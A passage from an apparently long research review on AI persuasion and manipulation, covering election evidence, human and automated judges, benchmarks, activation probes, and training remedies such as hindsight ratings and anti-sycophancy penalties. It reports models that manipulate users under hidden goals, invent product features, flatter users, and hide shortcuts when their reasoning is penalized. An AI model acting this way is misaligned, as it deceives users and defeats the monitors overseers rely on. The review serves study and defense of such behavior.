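Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, likewise separate receiving a message from accepting it. Simon cites their estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The saving is useful to a campaign, but much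 smaller than one would expect from the near-zero cost of generating the text.

Tadepalli (2026) makes a similar argument in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, based on the 2026 US midterm elections. He calls the laboratory setting "easy-mode persuasion" because participants have volunteered to read long messages and trust the source by default. In one campaign that used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% responded, and 10–20% of those, or two or three of every thousand people contacted, stayed engaged for an hour or more.

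Another firm's figures suggest a similar limit. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, Vector Political sent more than 3 million texts, which led to over 35,000 conversations. At the rate Lin and colleagues found in the US, those conversations would have changed about 1,400 votes across all the firm's races. A partner at the firm was still impressed by how many people engaged, and campaigns also use the conversations to learn what voters care about.

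Tadepalli's other election evidence is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, about 90% of it from Republicans, and Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. But Republicans might have done worse without the ads, and an ad is a poor test of what a chatbot can do in conversation. Many of the ads also showed scenes too absurd to believe, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*.

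He also points to foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. None of the five in OpenAI's first report, from 2024, reached many real people. Those operations predate the models that beat the debaters, but CNA describes a similar result in 2026, when three China-linked networks drew attention mostly from their own accounts. CNA also quotes Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, who warns that some operations may not have come to light. Successful covert campaigns would be the hardest to find, so the lack of known cases is only moderate evidence that none exist.

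Even people who engage may be harder to persuade if they distrust the source. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short message saying that the AI was biased against their party reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 28%, and people argued back more. Earlier warnings about sponsored books and slanted writing assistants had less effect, perhaps because they didn't present the AI as a political opponent. Public arguments about which chatbots favor which party could therefore make all chatbots less persuasive.

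One reply to both Simon and Tadepalli is that AI companies, unlike campaigns, already have people's attention, since hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a more extreme hypothetical, in which AI systems influence a person's allies, social media and most of the information they see, so the person can no longer avoid AI.

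The experiment by Velez and colleagues is the best available test of the simpler version of this reply, and it counts against it. Their chatbot had its users' attention for two months but barely changed their views on the policy. However, this was a single chatbot, and its users could hear other views everywhere else, so the experiment provides little evidence about what would happen if many systems pushed in the same direction.

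Any effect of the slant in today's chatbots would also be hard to detect as a change of opinion, because it would probably make people surer of what they already think. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit in which 160 Americans asked their own ChatGPT accounts about the election just before the midterms. With memory turned on, answers leaned slightly toward the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright.

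### Does this protect purchases and ratings?

Most of what limits political persuasion would not stop an answer from influencing its own rating. A paid rater has to read the answer, and the topic always comes up because the answer is what the rater is judging. The influence has to last only until the rater submits the rating, so fading within a month makes no difference. In these respects, rating an answer is more like the laboratory conversations than like eight weeks of everyday use.

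Purchases and personal decisions fall somewhere in between. People who ask a chatbot which tracker to buy have raised the topic themselves, want an answer and may act on it within minutes. They are also less likely than someone discussing taxes to have a settled opinion.

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was clearly better. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced the share of people who chose the better one by almost 30 percentage points. The chatbot was just as influential when the researchers presented it as a bank's and disclosed the bank's interest. This was an online experiment, though, and a real investor could take a week to think or ask a friend. An eight-week trial of covert shopping or personal advice would provide more evidence about manipulation than another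 trial on politics.

A small change in attitudes doesn't guarantee a small change in behavior. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both and found sizable effects on what people did. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite it as evidence that effects on attitudes and behavior can be uncorrelated. An opinion survey might therefore miss a chatbot that gets people to sign or donate without changing their opinions much.

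The eight-week experiment also tested only one element of manipulation, a hidden purpose. A covert argument can consist of accurate facts and sound reasons, so from its failure to change minds we can infer little about whether guilt, flattery or invented evidence would change them.

The small average effect also doesn't rule out large effects on a few people. The chatbot argued against every participant's view, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a model singles out the users who are easiest to influence, as Williams and colleagues' models did.

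## Can automated judges, benchmarks and probes catch what raters miss?

Following thousands of people for weeks is too slow and expensive to repeat for every new version of a model. A language model used as an automated judge can review millions of transcripts instead. Judges are good at spotting clear examples of a tactic, such as an appeal to guilt, but much less reliable on borderline cases, where people disagree too. Their verdicts also barely correlate with how much a conversation changes someone's beliefs.

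### How do people label a conversation as manipulative?

Researchers need human labels to train an automated judge or check its accuracy. *MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) provides labels for 4,000 two-person movie-script dialogues selected as likely to contain manipulation. It defines manipulation as using language to influence or control someone's psychological state or perception for the manipulator's benefit. Three students read each dialogue and said whether it contained manipulation. If it did, they chose from 11 techniques, such as shaming or feigning innocence, and could also name the weakness being exploited, such as low self-esteem.

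All three students gave the same answer for 2,915 dialogues, or 73%. Any two of them agreed about 82% of the time, but roughly two-thirds of all their answers were "yes", so they would have agreed about 55% of the time by chance. Kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is (0.82 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55), or about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

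Agreement was lower when people had to name the manipulation technique, as in *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), which used conversations among several speakers, and *CLAIM* (2025), which used courtroom dialogues. Agreement was higher in *What People Choose Not to Say* (2026), where labelers could see all the relevant evidence and judged whether speakers had manipulated information. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) had people look for specific behaviors in chats with AI companions.

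| Dataset | What people labeled | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Any manipulation in movie dialogues | 0.596 |
| *SELF-PERCEPT* | Techniques in group conversations | 0.429 |
| *CLAIM* | Techniques in courtroom dialogues | 0.41 |
| *What People Choose Not to Say* | Manipulated information, with full evidence | 0.782 |
| *From Reliance to Overreliance* | Specific behaviors in companion chats | 0.60 or more for 34 of 36 behaviors |

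The datasets use slightly different formulas and very different material, so small gaps mean little. But people seem to agree more when they can check the facts or when the question is concrete.

*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) used an automated scorer to label influence tactics in conversations between AI agents, then had 247 ordinary readers check the labels. They rejected about a third of the labels for manipulation, social engineering or commitment, compared with about a fifth for the other techniques. The scorer had flagged two behaviors that many people would consider normal in an office: reframing a finding (labeled manipulation) and making a decision visible to managers (labeled social engineering).

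### What can a judge learn from these labels?

Disagreement among labelers limits how well a judge's score can measure its accuracy. The three students split two to one on 27% of the dialogues, so a judge that always matched the majority would still contradict about 9% of their individual answers. The "correct" label for each of those dialogues is the majority's answer, which three other students might have reversed.

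The models that Wang and colleagues tested fell far short of this limit. Of the 899 dialogues that all three students considered harmless, GPT-4 Turbo flagged 312 as manipulative, and a small Llama 2 model flagged 895. The researchers noticed that GPT models tended to mistake profanity and other rudeness for manipulation. After training on the students' labels, a larger Llama 2 model was right on 77% of the dialogues with unanimous labels, compared with the 69% it would have gotten right by calling every dialogue manipulative.

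Newer systems do better. In *What People Choose Not to Say*, labels from a group of GPT-based agents agreed with a person's labels at 0.819, slightly more than two people's labels agreed with each other. However, the agents and the people had evidence that a judge reading an ordinary chat would lack.

High agreement doesn't show that the labels are right. If a chatbot leaves out an important fact and none of the labelers know about it, they will all agree that nothing is wrong, and a judge trained on their labels will learn to miss the omission. Labelers do have an advantage over raters, because they are looking for manipulation and aren't its targets. A judge can check every conversation in the same way.

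### What do the benchmarks measure?

Three benchmarks use judges to compare models: *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) and *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026).

| | Kran and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Yue and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test material | 660 single prompts | 572 persuasion tasks, up to 15 turns | 1,000 scenarios, 4 turns |
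| Models tested | 14 | 8 | 13 |
| User | Fixed prompt | Simulated by GPT-4o | Simulated by GPT-4o |
| Judge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
| Match with human labels | Kappa of 0.70–0.75 | 92.6% of verdicts correct | Correlation of 0.459 |
| Effect on real people | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

Kran and colleagues wrote prompts to draw out six "dark patterns", designs that push users toward things they didn't intend. On average, models showed the pattern being tested in 48% of replies, but the prompts invited bad answers, so this rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. The most common pattern, at 79%, was changing the meaning of a statement the user wanted rephrased. Sycophancy was the rarest, at 13%. The harmful content category includes requests such as an essay in favor of starvation diets, and a model that complies isn't necessarily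 manipulating the user.

Agreement also varied widely by category, which the overall kappa doesn't show. All three judges matched people closely on harmful content (kappa of 0.90 or more), but on sycophancy their kappas ranged from 0.27 to 0.73. The judge with a kappa of 0.27 still agreed with people on 89% of replies, because sycophancy was rare and answering "no" was usually right.

Liu and colleagues tested whether models refuse unethical persuasion tasks and which tactics they use when they accept. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most of the tasks but used unethical tactics heavily in the rest, so a test of refusals alone would have been misleading about how it persuades. The comparison with other models is less certain, because each model accepted a different set of tasks and the judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the researchers gave models harmless goals and told them about the simulated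 user's weaknesses, Claude's score for manipulative emotional appeals rose from 1.29 to 1.77 on a scale from 0 to 2.

Yue and colleagues gave every model a hidden goal and a description of the user's vulnerabilities, then scored each of 15 strategies from 0 to 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 points out of 150. GPT-5.4 scored significantly lower despite being about as capable, so manipulation doesn't simply increase with ability.

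These scores depend heavily on the judge's instructions, which were to count even "one extra empathetic sentence" if the model had planned it. The judge's scores also account for only about 21% of the variation in people's scores (the square of the 0.459 correlation). Yue and colleagues consider the judge reliable because the correlation is highly significant, but with 1,680 dialogues, significance shows only that the correlation isn't zero.

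They also report a correlation of −0.89 between manipulation and the user's ability to resist it. This is weak evidence about people because the same judge scored both quantities, and the researchers had told the simulated user to waver 30–60% of the time when the chatbot targeted a weakness.

### Do a judge's scores track changes in belief?

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) tested detection methods against real people's beliefs. In the study, 1,035 people in the US and UK asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some groups, GPT-4o had a hidden goal, either harmful or beneficial. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers then had GPT-4o score the transcripts using prompts from earlier detection work.

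The correlation between a verdict of manipulation and the size of the belief change was −0.022 with the prompt from Wang and colleagues and 0.039 with the prompt from *CLAIM*. The only significant correlation was still very weak, at 0.137, and came from Liu and colleagues' general rating of persuasiveness.

Shen and colleagues point out that these methods were built to find tactics, not to predict their effects. A person may also change their mind because of good advice, or move the slider slightly for no reason, so even a perfect detector of manipulation wouldn't closely match belief changes. But the result fits the finding by Akbulut and colleagues that using more manipulative cues doesn't consistently change more minds.

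Asking a model to predict the belief change directly worked better. Given the transcript and the person's starting belief, four models made predictions that correlated with the actual changes at 0.38 to 0.46. Part of this correlation may come from the starting belief alone, since someone who starts at 95 has little room to go up. GPT-4o, the best of the four, had a typical error of 20 points, compared with about 22 for guessing the average change for everyone. Adding people's demographics and personality scores clearly helped only one model.

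### Why would most alerts be false?

Even an accurate judge produces mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. Sharma and colleagues estimated that 0.076% of Claude conversations had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. In a million conversations, that is 760 such conversations. A judge that catches 95% of them finds 722. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,240, it raises 9,992 false alarms, and only about 7% of its 10,714 alerts are correct.

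Catching every severe case would barely change that figure, but reducing false alarms would help a great deal:

| Harmless conversations wrongly flagged | False alarms per million conversations | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,992 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 42% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 88% |

To show with 95% confidence that a judge's false-alarm rate is below 0.01%, a developer would have to run the judge on about 30,000 conversations known to be harmless and get no false alarms. None of the benchmarks above has close to that many human labels.

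A second judge could recheck the alerts. If it were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first judge's, about 87% of the alerts it confirmed would be correct. In practice, two language models would probably misjudge many of the same conversations.

False alarms matter less when a developer only wants to compare two versions of a model. Suppose severe cases double from 0.076% to 0.152%. The first judge's flag rate would rise from about 1.07% to 1.14%. By the earlier sample-size formula, detecting that increase reliably would require about 340,000 conversations per version, which a large company has. But the comparison fails if the new version also writes in a style that triggers more false alarms.

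### What can probes add?

A judge reads what a model wrote, while a probe reads the model's internal activity. As a language model processes text, it represents each word fragment as a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation *h* by a weight *w*, adds up the results with a constant *b*, and turns the total into a probability:

P(sycophantic) = sigmoid(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)

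Suppose there were only two activations, 2.0 and −1.0, with weights of 0.8 and 0.5 and a constant of −0.1. The total would be 1.0 and the probability about 73%. Researchers find the weights by fitting the formula to labeled examples, without changing the language model. Running a probe takes very little extra computation because the model computes its activations anyway. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) found that in two families of small models, the signs of sycophancy are strongest in a few components in the middle layers.

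*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) tested whether a probe for one kind of sycophancy detects another. In one dataset, a user objected after the model corrected a false claim, and a sycophantic model gave in. In the other, the model had been neutral, and the user pressed it to endorse an opinion. The table gives the probability that the probe scores a random sycophantic example above a random non-sycophantic one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

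| Model | Probe trained on | Tested on false claims | Tested on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | False claims | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Opinions | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | False claims | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Opinions | 0.70 | 0.92 |

A probe trained on one kind of sycophancy works nearly as well on the other in Gemma, but loses much of its accuracy in Llama. Training on both kinds fixes this, with all scores at 0.92 or higher, but a developer can do that only for kinds of sycophancy they already know about.

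These probes also don't show that activations reveal more than the text. GPT-5 had labeled the examples by reading them, so the probes learned to reproduce verdicts that a judge could already give. A probe would add more if it could detect when a model says something it represents as false. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained such probes on Llama 3.3 70B. They were nearly perfect on the kind of data they were trained on but failed to detect sycophantic lies. A probe for deliberate deception also failed on the misleading models that Wen and colleagues trained.

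The training that turns a text predictor into a chat model may be part of the reason, because probes carried over better between sycophancy and other kinds of falsehood before that training than after it. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) offers a partial remedy. It had models play harmless and harmful characters, found the main differences in their activations, and trained probes on only those differences. These probes detected deception and sycophancy in new datasets better than ordinary probes did.

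In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained a probe to detect successful persuasion. They used the activations of a small Llama model as it read invented conversations, with about 100 successful and 100 unsuccessful attempts to persuade someone. They then tested the probe on conversations in which one person had asked another to give to charity. The probe was most accurate around the middle of these conversations, where people usually said whether they would donate, and less accurate near the end. In one conversation, the person refused to donate, but the probe's estimate of success rose again when the two said a friendly goodbye.

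So this probe mainly detects when someone has agreed, which is useful for searching large collections of transcripts. It doesn't show whether the persuader used good reasons or manipulation. Jaipersaud and colleagues trained another probe to classify appeals as logical, emotional or based on credibility. The labels were a problem again, because GPT-4 and a human labeler had an agreement score of only 0.33. They therefore measured how closely the probe matched another GPT model, but a match wouldn't show that either was right.

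### Is a model's written reasoning good evidence?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning can contain evidence of manipulation that the answer lacks. Suppose a shopping chatbot recommending a tracker decides not to mention the missing reviews because they would put the shopper off. It might then say only that the tracker is comfortable, which would look innocent to someone who hadn't read the reasoning.

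Yue and colleagues' judge compares a model's reasoning with its reply. For example, it marks a model down for posing as neutral if the reasoning shows that the model had already settled on a conclusion. Such evidence was unusually easy to find in their experiment because they instructed each model to write down how it would achieve its hidden goal. The method can also create false alarms, because one rule treats a specific fact in the reply as fabricated if the reasoning gives no basis for it. A model may know a true fact without writing down where it came from.

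An explicit plan to mislead is better evidence of manipulation than innocent-looking reasoning is of its absence. A model that has learned a manipulative habit from feedback may have no plan to write down, and the therapy model that Williams and colleagues trained usually justified its harmful advice as good for the user. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) reported that penalizing visible signs of shortcuts in a model's reasoning can hide the shortcuts instead of preventing them. Training a model to avoid suspicious reasoning may therefore remove the evidence of manipulation without stopping it.

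### Which kinds of manipulation leave evidence in the text?

Some manipulation tactics are visible in a single reply, such as when a chatbot claims to be a licensed counselor or tells a lonely user that it will be hurt if they leave. An automated judge given a concrete definition of the tactic can find these cases, even if the user was too absorbed in the conversation to object.

A judge can detect invented or omitted facts only if it has something to compare the reply with. In the fitness-tracker experiment, the judge would need the product listings to detect that the chatbot was steering people away from 6,500 good reviews. Williams and colleagues' training filters could catch lies about bookings because they had access to the error message that users didn't see.

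Other manipulation shows up only across many conversations. The bookselling chatbot described unsponsored books briefly and flatly, but any one description might look fair. A tester who compared hundreds of recommendations could see that the chatbot kept favoring sponsored books. To detect targeting, the tester has to send the same question under different user profiles and check whether the advice changes. Neither test needs data about real people, but the tester must guess which products or user characteristics matter.

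A transcript can't show what someone would have believed without the conversation, whether they would approve of the influence if they knew about it, or whether they are becoming dependent on the chatbot. Answering those questions requires experiments with people, like the ones described earlier. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, labelers agreed least about whether users were distressed after a conflict and whether they felt compelled to come back, both of which depend on the user's state of mind. For 13 other harms on their list, the researchers found no confirmed cases in the transcripts, which could mean the harms were absent or happened after the chat ended.

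## Which changes to feedback and training reduce manipulation?

Several changes reduce manipulation in experiments, but each addresses only some of its causes. Showing raters an answer's consequences helps when the answer raised false hopes, but not when it changed what the rater cares about. Training against sycophancy works on the kinds that developers can already measure. A tool that pointed out manipulative tactics to users had a large effect in one trial, but it got its information from the manipulative chatbot itself.

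### Showing raters the consequences first

Someone who rates a shopping chatbot right after the chat has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot's answers shape that guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, replace the guess with a simulated outcome:

1. The chatbot advises a user, who picks one of three products or buys nothing.
2. Another language model simulates what happens next, such as whether the product has the feature the user needed.
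3. The rater sees this outcome, then compares the conversation with another one.
4. Training uses the comparisons in the usual way.

Waiting for real consequences would take longer and would mean letting people make bad purchases.

In the main task, the chatbot could see each product's price and eight features, but the user could not. An AI played both user and rater. The researchers scored each outcome by its "true utility", which was −1 for a product without the required feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,500 when a suitable television cost $1,200 scored 0.8.

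When a small Llama 2 model was trained on immediate ratings, its average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. In one example, a model trained this way said that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When the small Llama 2 model was trained on hindsight ratings instead, its average rating was 0.41, but true utility rose to 0.18.

Liang and colleagues then tested two Llama 3 chatbots on 200 people. Participants asked about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. The study measured regret by whether buyers chose to return the product.

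| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first ratings would have had no reason to choose the better chatbot. The second ratings show that real people, not just simulated ones, rate a chatbot lower once they know the results of its advice.

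However, the purchases were imaginary, and each had one clear requirement that the product either met or didn't. Advice about a quarrel has no such requirement to check it against. Hindsight also corrects only people's expectations about what would happen. If a chatbot had persuaded buyers that 8K resolution doesn't matter, learning that their television lacked it might not have lowered their rating.

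### What if the simulated consequences are wrong?

Liang and colleagues argue that a simulator's mistakes do less damage than a rater's false hopes, because the chatbot can't influence those mistakes as long as the simulator doesn't read the conversation. They tested this by replacing their 70-billion-parameter simulator with the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model. True utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate ratings.

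A chatbot can still exploit mistakes that it can't influence. Suppose the simulator predicts that 80% of pre-order products will arrive and work, when only 40% do. The chatbot can't say anything to raise that figure, but training will reward it for steering people toward pre-order products. A test that averages over many kinds of product could easily miss an error like this.

The simulation must also look far enough ahead. For a simulation that stops after N steps, Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how far off a comparison can be:

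largest error = γ^(N+1) × (best reward − worst reward) / (1 − γ)

Here γ is a number below 1 that sets how much less each later step counts. With weekly steps, a γ of 0.9 and weekly rewards between 0 and 1, the total reward is at most 10 points. A simulation that stops after four weeks could be wrong by up to 5.9 points, and one that stops after 50 weeks by only 0.05. Simulating an hour or a day would therefore reveal little about whether someone is becoming dependent on a chatbot.

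### Raters with outside help

Developers could instead try to protect the rater's judgment. Independent raters are harder for a model to target than users, and they have no personal stake in being told they were right. But a sentence that makes missing reviews seem unimportant can sway these raters too. Asking raters to write down what matters in a tracker before they read anything might help.

Another option is to have a second AI criticize the answer, for instance by pointing out that it never mentions the missing reviews. In a debate, two AIs argue for different answers, and each can expose what the other left out. In the earlier tracker example, a critique that removed 2 of the manipulative answer's 3 extra points would cut that answer's chance of winning from 73% to 27%, but a critique that removed less than 1 point would leave it ahead.

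The conspiracy experiments suggest that criticism can have an effect of this size, but the AI that corrected people in them had access to the first AI's secret instructions. A critic of ordinary answers would have only the text and whatever facts it could look up. A critic trained on raters' approval also has the same incentive as the model it criticizes, because raters may reward objections that merely sound convincing.

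### Scoring answers by earlier preferences

The rater's original standards would have put the honest tracker answer first. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried using such standards to train systems that choose what people see in a feed. They scored each recommendation in three ways and added the scores:

- by the user's current preferences;
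- by the user's preferences at the start;
- by the preferences the user would have developed if the feed had been random, which the researchers call "natural" shifts.

Nobody can observe preferences directly, so researchers trained a model to infer them from users' past choices and predict how a new recommender would change them. They tested the method on simulated users designed to be more profitable once the recommender had moved them toward certain preferences. The table compares two recommenders that planned ahead.

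| Scored by | Trained on current preferences only | Trained on all three scores |
|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The first recommender gave people what they had come to like, but it had no value by their original preferences. Training on all three scores fixed this but reduced engagement by about 30%, a loss that Carroll and colleagues consider slight but a company might not. Training with predicted preferences instead of the true ones worked nearly as well. The predictions overrated the manipulative recommender, giving it a total of 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36, but they still ranked it below the other recommender.

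Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, remove the reward for changing people without penalizing change itself. They divide a situation into a "delicate" part z, such as a user's preferences, and everything else, s. The delicate part is easy to manipulate, and it is hard to say what it ought to be. The system picks the action a that maximizes

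expected reward(s after action a, z after a default action)

In one example, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent could push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person to get the higher reward. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person will stay on the path no matter what the agent does, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path.

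For the trackers, the default could be a neutral answer. The manipulative answer would then score 4 points instead of 7, because changing the rater's view of reviews would no longer count in its favor.

A system that isn't rewarded for changing people can still change them by accident. Farquhar and colleagues simulated a recommender whose users grew fonder of whatever it showed them. The path-specific objective slowed this drift in preferences with little loss of accuracy but did not stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. Similarly, a chatbot that learned sales talk from its training text could keep using it. The path-specific objective also needs an estimate of how preferences would have developed otherwise. Experiments alone can't provide that estimate beyond a single step, so it depends on further assumptions.

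### Would this stop people from learning?

Both methods can block good influence along with bad, as Carroll and colleagues illustrated in 2024 with their therapy chatbot. If a student dreads math, even lessons they would come to love score very badly by their initial preferences. The natural-shift baseline doesn't help if the student would come to love math only with a good tutor, and a path-specific objective doesn't reward the tutor for that change. Carroll and colleagues also warned in 2022 against systems that try to keep preferences static.

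*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) discusses the partial solution of following preference changes that come from people learning more about what they want. That would cover a student who discovers that they enjoy proofs. But some changes leave people no better informed, as when a new parent stops caring about promotion, so there is no better-informed view to defer to. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) concludes that developers need to understand why a preference changed before deciding whether training should follow it.

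A person may also have no earlier preference to protect. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through the interaction itself, which seems likely for someone who had never thought about fitness trackers before asking. Freezing preferences could also harm societies as well as individuals. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) modeled societies that use AI heavily and found a risk that AI aligned to fixed values would lock those values in.

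These objections are weaker if a large preference shift triggers an investigation instead of an automatic penalty, as Carroll and colleagues also suggest in their 2022 paper. Investigators could then tell people how the chatbot influenced them and ask whether they stand by their new views.

### Changing what training rewards

The simplest change is to give user ratings less weight. In Meta's trial, a lower weight on hearts harmed helpfulness less than a higher weight did, but the chatbot still said "bye" more often than a version trained without them. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes reducing the weight of user satisfaction when it conflicts with a correction the user needs. This requires a way to detect when a correction is needed, which is easier for questions about arithmetic than for questions about a quarrel.

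Giving user ratings less weight reduces manipulation only if another part of the reward penalizes it. Suppose a manipulative tactic raises the user's rating by 1 point, and an honesty check catches the tactic half the time and deducts 1 point. With ratings at full weight, the tactic raises the total reward by 0.5 points on average. With ratings weighted at 0.3, it lowers the reward by 0.2 points on average. If the check never catches the tactic, the tactic raises the reward at any rating weight above zero.

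Rewarding accuracy can help reduce manipulation, as Wen and colleagues found, but it doesn't prevent a model from choosing true facts that mislead. Such facts helped GPT-4o raise people's belief in conspiracy theories even when it was told to be accurate.

A reward for respecting people's autonomy could catch some manipulation that a reward for accuracy misses, but it is harder to define. If it relied on labels like those Sharma and colleagues used for disempowerment, it would also penalize a model for telling a hungry user with a deadline to stop and eat.

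### Training directly against sycophancy

A model can look less sycophantic by never changing its answer, even when the user has good evidence. Mohsin (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, therefore uses separate rewards for resisting pressure and for using the evidence provided, and also rewards consistency, factual correctness and not agreeing too readily. Training with these rewards reduced sycophancy in five models. Sycophancy fell by up to 17 points on a test where users suggest an answer in advance, a kind of pressure absent from training.

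*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes labeling each training example with how suggestible its evaluator is. In its test task, a model checks a user's answer to a simple addition problem. Correcting a wrong answer earns 1 point, and agreeing with it earns between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on the evaluator. After training, the model is given a label for an evaluator stricter than any it was trained on, in the hope that it will extend the pattern and stop agreeing with mistakes. But this training also rewards the model for agreeing with mistakes when the evaluator is suggestible, much as Williams and colleagues' models learned to do with gameable users.

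Sycophancy can also grow when hardly any of the training data looks sycophantic. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, studied this in OLMo 3, an open model trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In most pairs, the preferred answer came from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model. An AI judge considered fewer than 1% of the answers sycophantic, and more of those were rejected than preferred. The likely explanation is that OLMo 3 learned to write more like the large model, which is more than ten times as sycophantic as the small one in conversation.

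Removing 30,000 suspicious pairs barely helped, and neither did penalizing individual answers. Fel and colleagues had more success by penalizing the model's reasons for preferring an answer. They found a pattern in its internal activity that corresponds to sycophancy and measured how much its preference for one answer over the other depended on that pattern:

training loss = ordinary loss + λ × average of (dependence on the pattern)²

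The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. With the penalty, the model kept nearly all the benefits of this training stage without becoming more sycophantic. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. A newly trained probe could still detect sycophancy in the model's activity, so the penalty had not hidden it.

The test counted how often a model changed its answer to a multiple-choice question after the user said the answer was wrong. A model that rarely changed its answers would do well even if its first answers were wrong. The method also kept sycophancy at its earlier level without removing it, and Yao and colleagues found that models start changing their answers in response to objections before this stage.

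AI systems can now look for such fixes. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), teams of five Claude agents worked on ten problems for up to two days each. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the 2-billion-parameter target model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score it closed. They combined several benchmarks using a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve even one of them scored zero. In two comparisons of different tools for the AI agents, the teams with all the tools closed 23% and 29% of the gap on sycophancy. For all ten problems, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The agents' methods beat the best ideas from 28 human researchers, though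 the humans couldn't revise their ideas and each winning AI method was the best of about 150.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples. The trained model scored 65% in an audit covering all ten problems, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

But better benchmark scores don't guarantee better behavior. When Chen and colleagues made the agents look for more original methods, the winning method for reducing sycophancy did at least as well on the benchmarks but worse in longer conversations with an AI auditor. The agents also need a benchmark to improve on, so they can't fix a kind of manipulation that nobody has learned to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that such research could contain errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, leaving developers wrongly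 confident that they have succeeded.

### Showing users the tactics

Warnings about sponsored books and slanted writing assistants had little effect, but those warnings didn't identify which sentences to distrust. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested an interface that does. 488 Americans asked a chatbot for everyday advice, such as how to manage their money. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to steer people toward something harmful, such as risky investments.

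After the chatbot's third reply, 238 of the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag marked each manipulative reply as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking the tag highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic and explained what hidden goal it might serve. The other 250 participants used the same chatbot without the notice or tags.

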